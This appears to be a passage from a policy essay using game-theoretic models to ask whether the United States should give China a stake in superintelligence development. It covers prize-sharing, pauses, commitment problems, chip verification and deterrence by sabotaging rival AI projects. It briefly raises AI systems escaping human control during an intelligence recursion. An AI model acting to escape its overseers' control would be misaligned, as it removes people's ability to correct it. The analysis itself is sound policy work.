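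An agreement could guarantee the trailing state a share of the prize if both states pause and the leader wins. For pausing to match racing, the trailing state needs about 0.0375 (0.306 − 0.269) in extra expected payoff. It will lose 73.1 per cent of the time, so its share after a defeat has to be 0.0375 / 0.731, or about 5.1 per cent of the prize. A slightly larger share makes pausing its best reply. The leading state's expected payoff falls from 0.731 to 0.694, which is still better than the 0.596 it would get by racing against a paused rival, and much better than the 0.497 it would get with no agreement.

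The leader could afford more. It would keep pausing for any payment up to 18.4 per cent of the prize, so there is a range over which the two could bargain. The range depends heavily on *C*:

| C | Smallest payment the trailing state would accept | Largest payment the leading state would make |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 5.1% | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 27.2% |

Sharing the prize lowers the minimum *C* for a stable mutual pause from 1.57 to about 0.50. Below that, no division works, because the two states' expected gains from racing alone add up to more than the whole prize. Between 0.50 and 0.70, a payment creates only a trust dilemma, in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. A stake can therefore make a pause possible with less fear of catastrophe, but two governments with no such fear would still race.

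The share of the prize offered to the trailing state can be small because the state receives it only if it pauses. If China instead expected to benefit from a safe American victory whether or not it joined, for instance because the technology spread, that benefit would have to reach 22 per cent of the prize to have the same effect.

The calculation assumes, above all, that the trailing state is certain to receive its promised share. If it thought it had only an even chance of receiving it, the share would have to double to about 10.3 per cent. If it thought the chance was below 28 per cent, even the largest share the leader would promise would be too small. The prize must also be divisible, which is easier to imagine for income than for military dominance. Each state must also be able to see that the other has paused, and both must agree on the gap and on *C*.

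Who receives the money also matters. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state is not a single actor, and that an American president facing an election may favour what helps in the next vote over what helps the country in the long run. Similarly, a payment to the Chinese treasury might not satisfy a company whose founder wants to build superintelligence. Beijing would have to restrain the company or compensate it separately, and the 5.1 per cent figure leaves out the cost of doing either.

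### Leverage that shrinks as the gap grows

The same calculation helps explain why a trailing state might want to settle the rules early. Its leverage comes from the harm it could do to the leader by racing. With *C* at 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leading state is worse off by 0.235 of the prize if the trailing state races. The loss falls to 0.137 at a gap of 0.4 and 0.025 at 0.8. A leader that far ahead has little reason to offer votes, or anything else, for its rival's restraint.

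A state that expects to fall further behind could use its current leverage to gain decision rights that would outlast it. If China secured a veto over changes to a compute threshold, for example, the veto would be as strong in 2032 as in 2027, even if China's laboratories had fallen years behind. An American negotiator who anticipated this would prefer to wait, or to offer something that could shrink with China's capability.

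*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a trailing state could instead make concessions to a leader that would otherwise stay out of an agreement. China might then have to accept stricter inspections than the United States to get any agreement.

### Whether danger deters anyone

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a conclusion similar to that of the preprint with fewer moving parts. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, has two identical countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A country that develops at the normal rate while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one half.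 Acceleration is irresistible when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by what winning adds. If this product is smaller than *c*, the countries face a trust dilemma instead.

Suppose, for illustration, that first place is worth 10 (*A*), second place is worth 2 (*B*) and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.2, a gain of 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, so each country holds back only if the shared loss exceeds 1.6. If a stake requires the winner to hand over 2 points, the gap between first and second place falls from 8 to 4, and the threshold falls to 0.8. Because the countries are identical, each is equally likely to give or receive, so the transfer resembles mutual insurance. When China is behind, the United States is more likely to give, which makes the same transfer much harder to defend in Congress.

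Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs and differing perceptions among the things their model omits. They also suggest that being second may have advantages, since a follower can benefit from the leader's work. Like Chan, they think China may care more about using AI widely than about leading at the frontier, which would mean a lower winner's advantage for China. In the example based on the preprint, the trailing state pauses at any *C* once *W* is below about 0.39. Such a state would be easy to persuade but would have less reason to make concessions for an agreement.

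Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes the idea that a greater danger makes restraint more likely. In his model two states are already racing and each decides when to deploy AGI. The system is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy and works safely with probability π. If it fails, both states lose *D*. The first to deploy keeps a share 1 − *S* of the value and the other gets *S*. Their payoffs are

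leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state subtracts one from the other to decide whether to deploy first. Deploying first is better once *V* exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large *D* is.

If *I* is 1, π is 0.8, *S* is 0 and *D* is 10, each state would rather deploy first than second once *V* exceeds 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds 3.75. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region". In it, a state deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by coming second. Raising *D* raises the upper figure but not the lower one, so the region grows with the danger.

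Tan and Roussel and colleagues reach different results because their models give the cautious state different alternatives. In Tan's model, a state that holds back leaves deployment to a rival whose system is just as likely to fail, so holding back makes it no safer. In Roussel and colleagues' preprint, a state that pauses when its rival has also paused removes the risk. If Beijing believes that American companies will deploy superintelligence whatever China does, Tan's model is the better description, and warnings about catastrophe will not slow China down. An agreement has to make American restraint believable before the danger gives China a reason to stop. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is closer to the preprint, finding that risks which accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

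Wanting protection from the leader's accidents can even give a state a reason to race. Tan considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system would be safe with a probability of 0.8 and its rival's with 0.7. With *D* at 10, deploying first is worth an extra 10 × 0.1 = 1 point, because it prevents the riskier deployment. That offsets everything the state would otherwise lose by deploying in the example, so it would go first however little the system was worth. Common safety rules would weaken this motive by raising China's estimate of American safety, and the right to inspect American laboratories might do the same. Neither would necessarily require the United States to hand over technology.

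Tan also proposes sharing the prize, but his model requires a much larger share. With the numbers above, setting his two thresholds equal shows that the follower's share must reach 40 per cent before the suicide region closes. In the earlier example, 5.1 per cent was enough because the trailing state received it only if it paused, and because a mutual pause also made both states safe. The size of the stake needed therefore depends on whether the agreement stops the race or only compensates the loser.

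### Time to catch up

All the calculations based on the preprint describe a single, simultaneous choice, but real governments can watch each other, change course and retaliate. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that the losing state might also later build its own superintelligence, creating a second risk of catastrophe.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed. The risk of disaster is zero while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, and positive once it goes beyond that. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

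In one equilibrium, unequal rivals stop racing. The follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows or pauses, sometimes after racing a little further. Once they are level, both advance no faster than safety research. The follower's chance to catch up helps make this restraint stable, because a rival that is still behind has a strong reason to keep racing.

In one of the paper's examples, the leader starts exactly at the limit of what is safe, with a small lead. Each side's payoff is measured against its own initial rate of profit. Racing from the outset is worth 0.345 to the leader. If the leader slows down but the follower keeps racing after drawing level, the leader gets only 0.340. If both instead keep pace with safety research once they are level, applying the paper's formulas gives the leader 0.370. The follower gets 0.469, up from 0.345 in a permanent race.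 Compared with racing, the follower gains 36 per cent and the leader 7 per cent.

The leader's gain depends entirely on what the follower does after catching up. In this example, two patterns are stable: either both firms eventually restrain themselves or both race forever. Both patterns are possible because the danger of racing is 0.9. Restraint would not be stable if the danger were below 0.5, and permanent racing would not be stable if it were above 1.0. If capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader never waits, because the pause would be too long.

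The firms in the model earn profits continuously, and neither can permanently defeat the other. A government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent military dominance has far more to lose than they do by letting a rival catch up. The model is therefore more encouraging for a long period of gradual progress than for the last months before superintelligence.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also gives a trailing state a reason to favour openness. They find that mutual restraint becomes harder the longer a firm can hide its progress, because it can build up a lead before its rival responds. In a 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows anyone's capability, since a close race tempts them to cut corners only if they know it is close. But those teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to what they learn. Fudenberg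 and Koh's result is therefore more relevant to an agreement that lasts for years and leaves room for retaliation.

China's current lag is an uncertain guide to how long it would need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead implies. A follower learns from the leader's advances, and has less left to learn as it gets closer. A seven-month lag might therefore take well over seven months to close, even if the United States paused.

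The paper also finds a case in which slowing the leader makes the world less safe. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk reduces the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. This is because the ceiling slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. The trailing state gains time to catch up, but both countries face more risk.

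*Agreements Have a Clock* examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. The five-year pause is much longer than any current estimate of China's lag in released models. If China were allowed to develop up to the same level during the pause, the American lead in models would probably be gone by the end, and any remaining lead would have to come from chips and data centres.

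## What the leading state gains or loses by giving China a stake

If a five-year pause would use up most of the American lead, Washington has to ask what it would get in return. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, contains a small model of that decision. The paper studies agreements that work through tamper-resistant devices in AI chips, which would report or restrict what the chips do, but the model applies to any agreement that both states can check.

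### When a leader would join

Two states either keep to an agreement or race. Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement preserves the current balance of power and avoids the main dangers, and they give it a value of 1 to each state. Winning a race safely is worth *U*. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe that harms both sides. If *r* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *P* is the leading state's chance of winning if it doesn't, the leader joins when

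U × (1 − r) × P < 1.

The left side is what the leader can expect from racing. For a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning, the condition becomes *U* × (1 − *r*) < 1.25. Aarne and Petrie write that such a leader might still join, given plausible values. They consider a *U* of at most 1.5 and a risk of at least 10 per cent reasonable, but these values do not guarantee that it joins. At those limits, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08 times the status quo, so the leader stays out. At that *U*, it would join if it put the risk above about 17 per cent. If winning were worth twice as much as the status quo, the risk would have to exceed 37.5 per cent.

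Even a leading state that is certain to win has reason to give China a stake if the risk, *r*, is high enough. Aarne and Petrie print the condition as *r* > 1/*U*, but their inequality gives *r* > 1 − 1/*U*. If *U* is 1.5, the risk has to exceed one third, not two thirds.

With *U* at 1.5 and the risk at 10 per cent, the leader's decision depends on how likely it thinks it is to win:

| Leading state's chance of winning | Its payoff from racing | Trailing state's payoff from racing | Concession the leader needs |
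|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 | None |
| 65% | 0.88 | 0.47 | None |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The leader breaks even at 74 per cent. Above that, it needs a more attractive agreement, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer one. At 80 per cent, the trailing state gains 0.73 from an agreement, so it could concede something worth 0.08 and still be much better off. In most proposals the United States offers China something to stop, but here China would make the concession, perhaps by accepting fewer votes or a lower limit on its own training runs.

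In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leading state paused readily, but the trailing state needed a payment. The two models' results differ because they make different assumptions about what happens to the lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader will probably still win after a mutual pause, so it gives up little by pausing. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement ends the race, so the leader loses everything its lead was worth. China would therefore need a payment to accept a pause that preserves the American lead, but would have to make concessions in exchange for one that removes it.

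The numbers are rough. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 for the value of winning as a compromise between two kinds of government. One values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, so winning might be worth 2 to 10 to it. The other hardly cares about gains beyond its present position. They acknowledge that most states would rather lose to other humans than to a machine. If defeat were worth 0.3 to the United States, racing at 80 per cent would be worth 1.13, and China would have to concede more.

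Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, also argue that Chinese progress is a reason to cooperate. Writing after the Chinese model DeepSeek r1 had alarmed Washington, they use the analogy of a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should run, but a runner who starts level with the opponent should agree to call the race off. They concede that racing can be rational for a state with a very large lead, particularly if each further step ahead is worth more than the last.

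This is consistent with Roussel and colleagues' finding that level states are the most tempted to race, because two level states can both prefer a deal and still be tempted to break it. Roussel and colleagues let each state choose alone, while Goldstein and Salib compare racing with a deal under which both states stop.

### What sharing could buy

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing harms even the likely winner. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma that has the same payoffs as the table at the start. They then lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not achieve dominance. If China holds back, the United States now gets 3 whether it races or not.

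That weakens the case for racing less than it appears to, because if China races, the United States still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice if there is any chance that China will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that American restraint would itself make China less likely to race. On their payoffs, restraint is worth more than racing only if it cuts the probability that China races by more than a third. For example, if that probability would be 90 per cent when the United States races, racing is worth 1.2 to the United States, and holding back is worth more only if it lowers the probability below 60 per cent.

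Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is achievable because they see no real race to AGI yet. They point out that governments invest little in frontier systems, researchers still move between the two countries, and developers publish many leading models. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify as AGI approaches and the wider rivalry grows. If it does, restraint alone may not change Beijing's plans by a third. Giving China a stake could add to the effect of restraint, because China would lose the stake by racing.

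The United States would gain time for precautions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing partly as refusing rules that would slow one's own developers. If American officials believed China had stopped racing, they could require tests they would otherwise reject as too slow.

Sharing could also make war less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. China might also fear that American superintelligence could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this, but fear alone could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. Goldstein and Salib propose reducing this fear through a joint laboratory that would give both countries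 the most powerful systems at the same time.

A smaller concession would leave the United States' lead intact. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States show it would not use superior AI to "trample" its rivals. It argues that keeping the option to do so is not worth the risk of a preventive war, which would be extremely damaging to the United States. Such assurances would have to cover private companies too, because Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

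Aarne and Petrie describe a similar choice between two guarantees. With a sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps advancing but gives up weapons that would threaten other states or undermine their nuclear deterrents. With a balance-of-power guarantee, it gives up the chance to pull far ahead. Leading states would much prefer to guarantee sovereignty. But nobody can list weapons that do not exist yet, and by the time those weapons exist, a trailing state may be too weak to object. The trailing state therefore has another reason to settle the terms early and to press for a balance of power.

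Finally, export controls limit the chips China buys but not what it does with the chips it makes, which an agreement could cover. Aarne and Petrie would ideally have every chipmaking state fit verification devices to a large share of its data-centre chips, including those it keeps. China could still leave the agreement by making chips without the devices, but new production takes time, which would give the United States a chance to react. Supporters of controls can reply that a limit that doesn't need China's consent is worth more than one China may abandon, but Washington could keep some controls until China has shown that it complies.

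### Sabotage as leverage

China might also gain a stake by threatening the American project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

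Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, contrast nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack, with deterrence by sabotage, which threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage can therefore work even if nobody could prove who had carried it out. Its main target would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and might reach superintelligence within months or years. Governments would tell each other which activities they considered intolerable and respond to them in steps, starting with the mildest. Hendrycks and Khoja want this deterrence to hold for some years, until states have built a more verifiable arrangement. They believe frontier projects are too large to hide and, for now, hard to protect.

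Tan's model shows how a reliable threat would change the incentive to move first. Waiting makes a state no safer in his AI race, but in his nuclear standoff a state that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the numbers from the earlier example, his nuclear formula raises the threshold for moving first from 1.25 to 3.75. Deployment also becomes worth its risks at 3.75, so the "suicide region" disappears. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismisses deterrence because both countries share the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. Sabotage would answer this objection if it could reliably deny the winner the prize.

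Whether the threat of sabotage would also persuade the United States to negotiate depends on how much it would lose if its project were sabotaged. The American payoff is 1.08 from an undisturbed race and 1 from an agreement. If sabotage only reduced the payoff from racing to 1, the United States would lose nothing by trying. Even if sabotage worked nine times in ten, racing would still be worth slightly more than 1. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make the same objection, arguing that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme an enemy has destroyed.

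Suppose instead that sabotage wasted a huge investment and brought the two countries close to war, leaving the United States with an outcome worth 0.7. The United States would then prefer an agreement to racing once the chance of successful sabotage passed 21 per cent. At 50 per cent, racing would be worth 0.89, and the United States could give up as much as 0.11 to avoid it, so China could demand concessions instead of having to make them.

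This leverage would not shrink as China fell behind, unlike the leverage that comes from being able to race. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that advanced projects might use their own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses until covert interference stopped working. A rival could then threaten only military attack, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

Several critics doubt that the threat works even now. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks that AI may advance without a sudden jump, so that no country gains enough of a lead to dominate the others. Governments might then see no danger that justifies military action. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal assumes, so a government could miss a real breakthrough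 or attack a harmless project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the proposal also assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates most of these dangers, and that agreed warnings and transparency would reduce them. They also note that American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons have worked without a precise threshold, which is a fair defence of a vague threshold. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM protects nobody unless the relevant governments already believe in it. If Washington does not believe China's threat, the threat gives China no bargaining power, and Beijing could start a war that neither side expected by acting on it.

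An American strategist who takes the threat seriously could still prefer protecting the AI industry to giving China a stake. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the industry resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience would reduce what China could demand. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival might see heavy protection around a superintelligence project as a sign that its owner was preparing to seek dominance.

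### What the United States would give up

The obvious loss for the leading state is its lead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's more recent claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a call by Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in August 2026 for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If the winner of the race will dominate the world, no share of the income could compensate the leading state for losing it.

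A modest lead over China may decide very little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that much more advanced AI could bring world domination, but a winner might need to be 15 steps ahead, not one. China's lag of several months may be too small for that. Hendrycks and Khoja think that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could widen the gap quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a recursion would also make AI harder to control, and a government that lost control of its AI could not use it to dominate others. The value of the lead therefore depends on whether a recursion can be fast enough to leave China behind while the Americans running it stay in control. Nobody has shown whether this is possible.

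Opponents also fear that shared technology would leak. How much the United States would lose by sharing models depends on how well American companies can otherwise keep them secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand the most capable state attackers. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. If China can already steal a model, the United States loses less by sharing it, though China would still need the chips and expertise to use a stolen copy.

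Many Americans object to what the Chinese government would do with better AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that Beijing sees AI as a tool for authoritarian control of its population, and that Chinese dominance is the greatest AI risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. Giving China advanced models would strengthen its army and police, and restrictions on use are unlikely to prevent that completely.

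Even an agreement that transferred no models could have this effect. Aarne and Petrie warn that chips that run only with a licence from the local government would give that government more power over individual users. In China, such licences could help the state decide who may use AI at all. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that no single government could cut off a user. Chips that only reported their activity would not directly restrict anyone. The authoritarianism objection is therefore strong against shared models and single-country licences, but much weaker against common safety rules.

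China's record on keeping its promises also raises doubts. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support cyber theft of trade secrets. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement, which China denies. Goldstein and Salib offer New START as a better precedent. Under that treaty, the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons and inspected each other's arsenals, but the inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States and China should also calm their other disputes, including the one over Taiwan. A sceptic could as easily conclude that verification stops in a crisis, when both sides need it most.

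Aarne and Petrie's model suggests that a trailing China would have little to gain from cheating. With the values used above, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if it gives the cheater more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If China starts with a 20 per cent chance and a secret project doubles it, cheating is worth 0.54, while compliance is worth 1. Cheating would be more attractive if China had caught up during the agreement, or if its leaders valued winning far more than the model assumes.

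The most serious argument for keeping the lead is that a developer well ahead of its rivals can slow down near the end of the race, study its most capable systems and perhaps use them to improve its safety research. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument. In it, a stake that halved the American lead would make the leader less careful unless it also at least halved the enmity between the two states. Giving China powerful AI models without improving relations could therefore increase the danger.

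The time a lead provides helps only if the leader uses it for safety. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher to work on controlling more powerful AI, and promised the team responsible 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without keeping the promise, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. A government that thinks every delay helps China is unlikely to use its lead to be cautious. But an agreement that ended the United States' lead without holding China back would leave no extra time for safety work. For an American who cares most about safety, offering China votes on common rules is better than offering it early access to models.

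### A stake that China earns and a stake it is owed

The arguments so far would give China a stake because it can do things the United States wants to prevent, such as racing or sabotage. Another argument is that China has a claim even without leverage, because its citizens bear some of the risk. If an American company lost control of superintelligence, people in China could die with everyone else, although they had no say in the project and might never have shared in its profits.

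Aarne and Petrie consider giving every major participant a veto over changes to the rules built into AI chips. They first treat this as a flaw, because one state could block the whole industry. But they add that the veto might be justified, because AI development could affect humanity's survival and should perhaps go ahead only with the consent of all major stakeholders. They also note that a state could withhold its approval to extract unrelated concessions. They expect major states to refuse any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

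Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that would exercise the veto, so critics can object that its consent is not theirs. This is a good reason to doubt that Beijing would always vote in their interest. But they still have an interest in staying alive, and no other body can currently negotiate safety rules for them. Giving China a right to see the safety evidence for American systems would serve that interest more directly than giving it a share of the profits, and would strengthen the Chinese state less.

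The two arguments would also admit different countries. If states earn a place through the harm they can threaten, Russia has a claim despite its weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a country might prefer preventive war to falling hopelessly behind. Rewarding such threats could encourage other states to make them. If states earn a place because they are exposed to the risk, India has as strong a claim as China, and so does every small country with no capacity for sabotage. Fairness therefore supports giving China a voice, but not a private arrangement in which the United States and China decide for everyone else.

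## Why promises to share later are hard to believe

China would receive most of its stake years after the signing, whether it earned that stake through leverage or had a right to it. The income would come from models that nobody has built yet, and a vote on the compute threshold would matter in 2032 only if the United States still respected the result. China would have to give up its present leverage in return for these promises, and by then the United States may be far stronger and better able to break them.

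Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when fighting destroys what they could have divided between them. He found two explanations that hold even if both governments are rational. One is that each hides its strength or resolve to get better terms. The other is that both can see a deal they prefer to war but cannot trust each other to keep it, because no higher authority will enforce it. This second explanation does not require misunderstanding or greed. In Fearon's model, the states know each other's motives perfectly, yet one that expects to weaken may still attack. Even if it does not expect to be invaded, it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger.

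German leaders had this kind of fear in 1914, as Russia's military power grew. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have made it keep that promise once it grew stronger. Fearon thinks the fear made war more likely in combination with other causes, but doubts it was enough by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of his explanations to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the larger source of danger.

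### An example in five periods

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leading state and a trailing state divide a prize of 100 in each of five periods. The trailing state can act now, for instance by sabotage, and lock in 30 a period, or 150 in all. Acting destroys 20 a period, which leaves the leader 50 a period, or 250 in all. If the trailing state waits, the leader will be strong enough after the first period to give it nothing.

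Both states should want a deal, because acting wastes 100 in total. If the leader paid 30 in every period, the trailing state would do as well as it would by acting, and the leader would get 350 instead of 250. But the trailing state has no reason to believe the leader will keep paying after the first period. Before the balance changes, the leader can give it at most the whole first prize, which is worth 100. Acting brings 150, so the trailing state acts.

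To prevent this, the leader needs some binding way to guarantee the missing 50, which comes to 12.5 in each of the four later periods. The less it pays at first, the more it has to guarantee:

| Payment in the first period | Guarantee needed in each later period |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 22.5 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 0 | 37.5 |

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition for such failures. Let M be what a state can secure for itself from a given period onwards, and B everything there is to divide. If later payments count as much as present ones, bargaining breaks down when

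M(leader, next period) − M(leader, now) > B − [M(leader, now) + M(trailing state, now)].

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, the leader can secure 250 now and 400 after the first period, a shift of 150. The saving is 500 − (250 + 150), or 100. The shift exceeds the saving by 50, which only a guarantee can supply.

The result depends on how much the trailing state could gain by acting. If it would gain 20 or less per period, the first prize would be enough, and the leader would not need to guarantee anything. A conflict between nuclear powers might well leave China with less than that. An American who believes this can reasonably refuse to bind the United States, though refusing is dangerous if Beijing expects to gain more from acting than Washington thinks.

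Speed matters too. Suppose that the leader pulls away gradually, so that the trailing state could lock in 30 a period by acting in the first period, 20 by acting in the second, 10 in the third and nothing after that:

| Period | Total the trailing state gets by acting now | Payment that persuades it to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 70 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

Each payment compensates the trailing state for waiting one more period to act. The payments again add up to 150, but none exceeds the prize for its period. The trailing state never has to rely on a promise, because it can still act if the next payment doesn't arrive. Gradual progress in AI could therefore support a deal without a binding guarantee. An intelligence recursion that put one country far ahead within months would bring back the original problem.

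The first version of the example also assumes that the trailing state is certain of its fate. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a real adversary may doubt whether AI can give any country a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy its rivals. If Beijing gave each of these an even chance, and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent. If China kept its leverage and its 30 a period in all other cases, the four later periods would be worth 105 to it on average, and a first payment of 45 would be enough.

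### The same problem in reverse

Under an agreement that lets China catch up, the United States would expect its relative position to weaken. Suppose the two countries divide a prize worth 100 in each of five periods. Racing would bring the United States 70 a period, for a total of 350. An agreement would give it 80 a period, but China would draw level after two periods. If China then stays in the agreement, the United States gets 400 in total. If China leaves, the United States can expect only 40 in each remaining period, for a total of 280. Signing therefore makes sense for the United States only if it thinks the chance that China will stay is above 58 per cent. If it expects China to leave, even receiving the whole prize for the first two periods would bring its total to only 320, less than it would get by racing.

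China might not want to leave the agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's model, with the 10 per cent risk of catastrophe used earlier, once China had caught up it would leave only if it valued winning more than about 2.2 times as much as the status quo. But the United States cannot observe how much China values winning.

Concessions are most dangerous when they strengthen the side that receives them. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use the advantage to demand more, and the dispute ended in the Winter War. Chips and models resemble the islands, because China could use them to develop stronger AI and then bargain from a better position.

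The two fears call for opposite safeguards:

| Question | What would reassure China | What would reassure the United States |
|---|---|---|
| When does China receive its stake? | At the start | In stages, as it complies |
| Can the United States take it back? | No | Yes |
| Who stays strong enough to respond to a breach? | China, by catching up or keeping a credible threat | The United States, by keeping its lead |

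Keeping a copy of a model on Chinese servers would reassure Beijing but worry Washington. Washington would worry less if China used the model on American servers, but Beijing would worry more because Washington could switch it off.

### Making the promise binding

The most direct remedy is to hand over the stake at the start. As Lawfare observes, an AI model is software, so the leader can copy it at almost no cost and let the other side catch up at once. In Fearon's model, a rising state has a reason to give away some of its new strength, because doing so can remove the other side's motive to attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. But the leader can only hand over models it has already built. At the current pace, a model China received in 2027 could be well behind the frontier a year later, and China would again depend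 on an American promise for the next one. An instant catch-up is also the kind of sudden shift the United States has reason to fear.

Small reciprocal steps avoid a sudden shift in power. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also gives them military strength. They never fight if each small transfer changes the probability of victory only slightly. They may fight if one transfer changes it abruptly, as control of a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys a share *d* of the benefits, fighting is certain only if the probability jumps by at least *d*/(1 − *d*). If fighting destroys 20 per cent of the benefits, this threshold is 25 percentage points.

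Compute suits this step-by-step approach because the United States could release chips in batches and stop after any breach. A model is harder to share this way, since half of its parameters are of little use. The approach also relies on the injured side being able to retaliate. Fearon illustrates the difficulty with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate, because he would already be dead. Small steps could therefore work while AI is advancing gradually, but fail when one more step might decide the race.

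Each side could instead keep control of something the other needs. In the five-period example, the leader saves 50 by breaking its promise, so the trailing state must be able to withhold something worth more than 50 to the leader. China's rare earths and America's advanced chips already work roughly this way. If the stake is money, the leader could deposit 50 from its existing wealth with a neutral bank, which would pay out 12.5 a period, but it could not deposit a model that does not exist yet.

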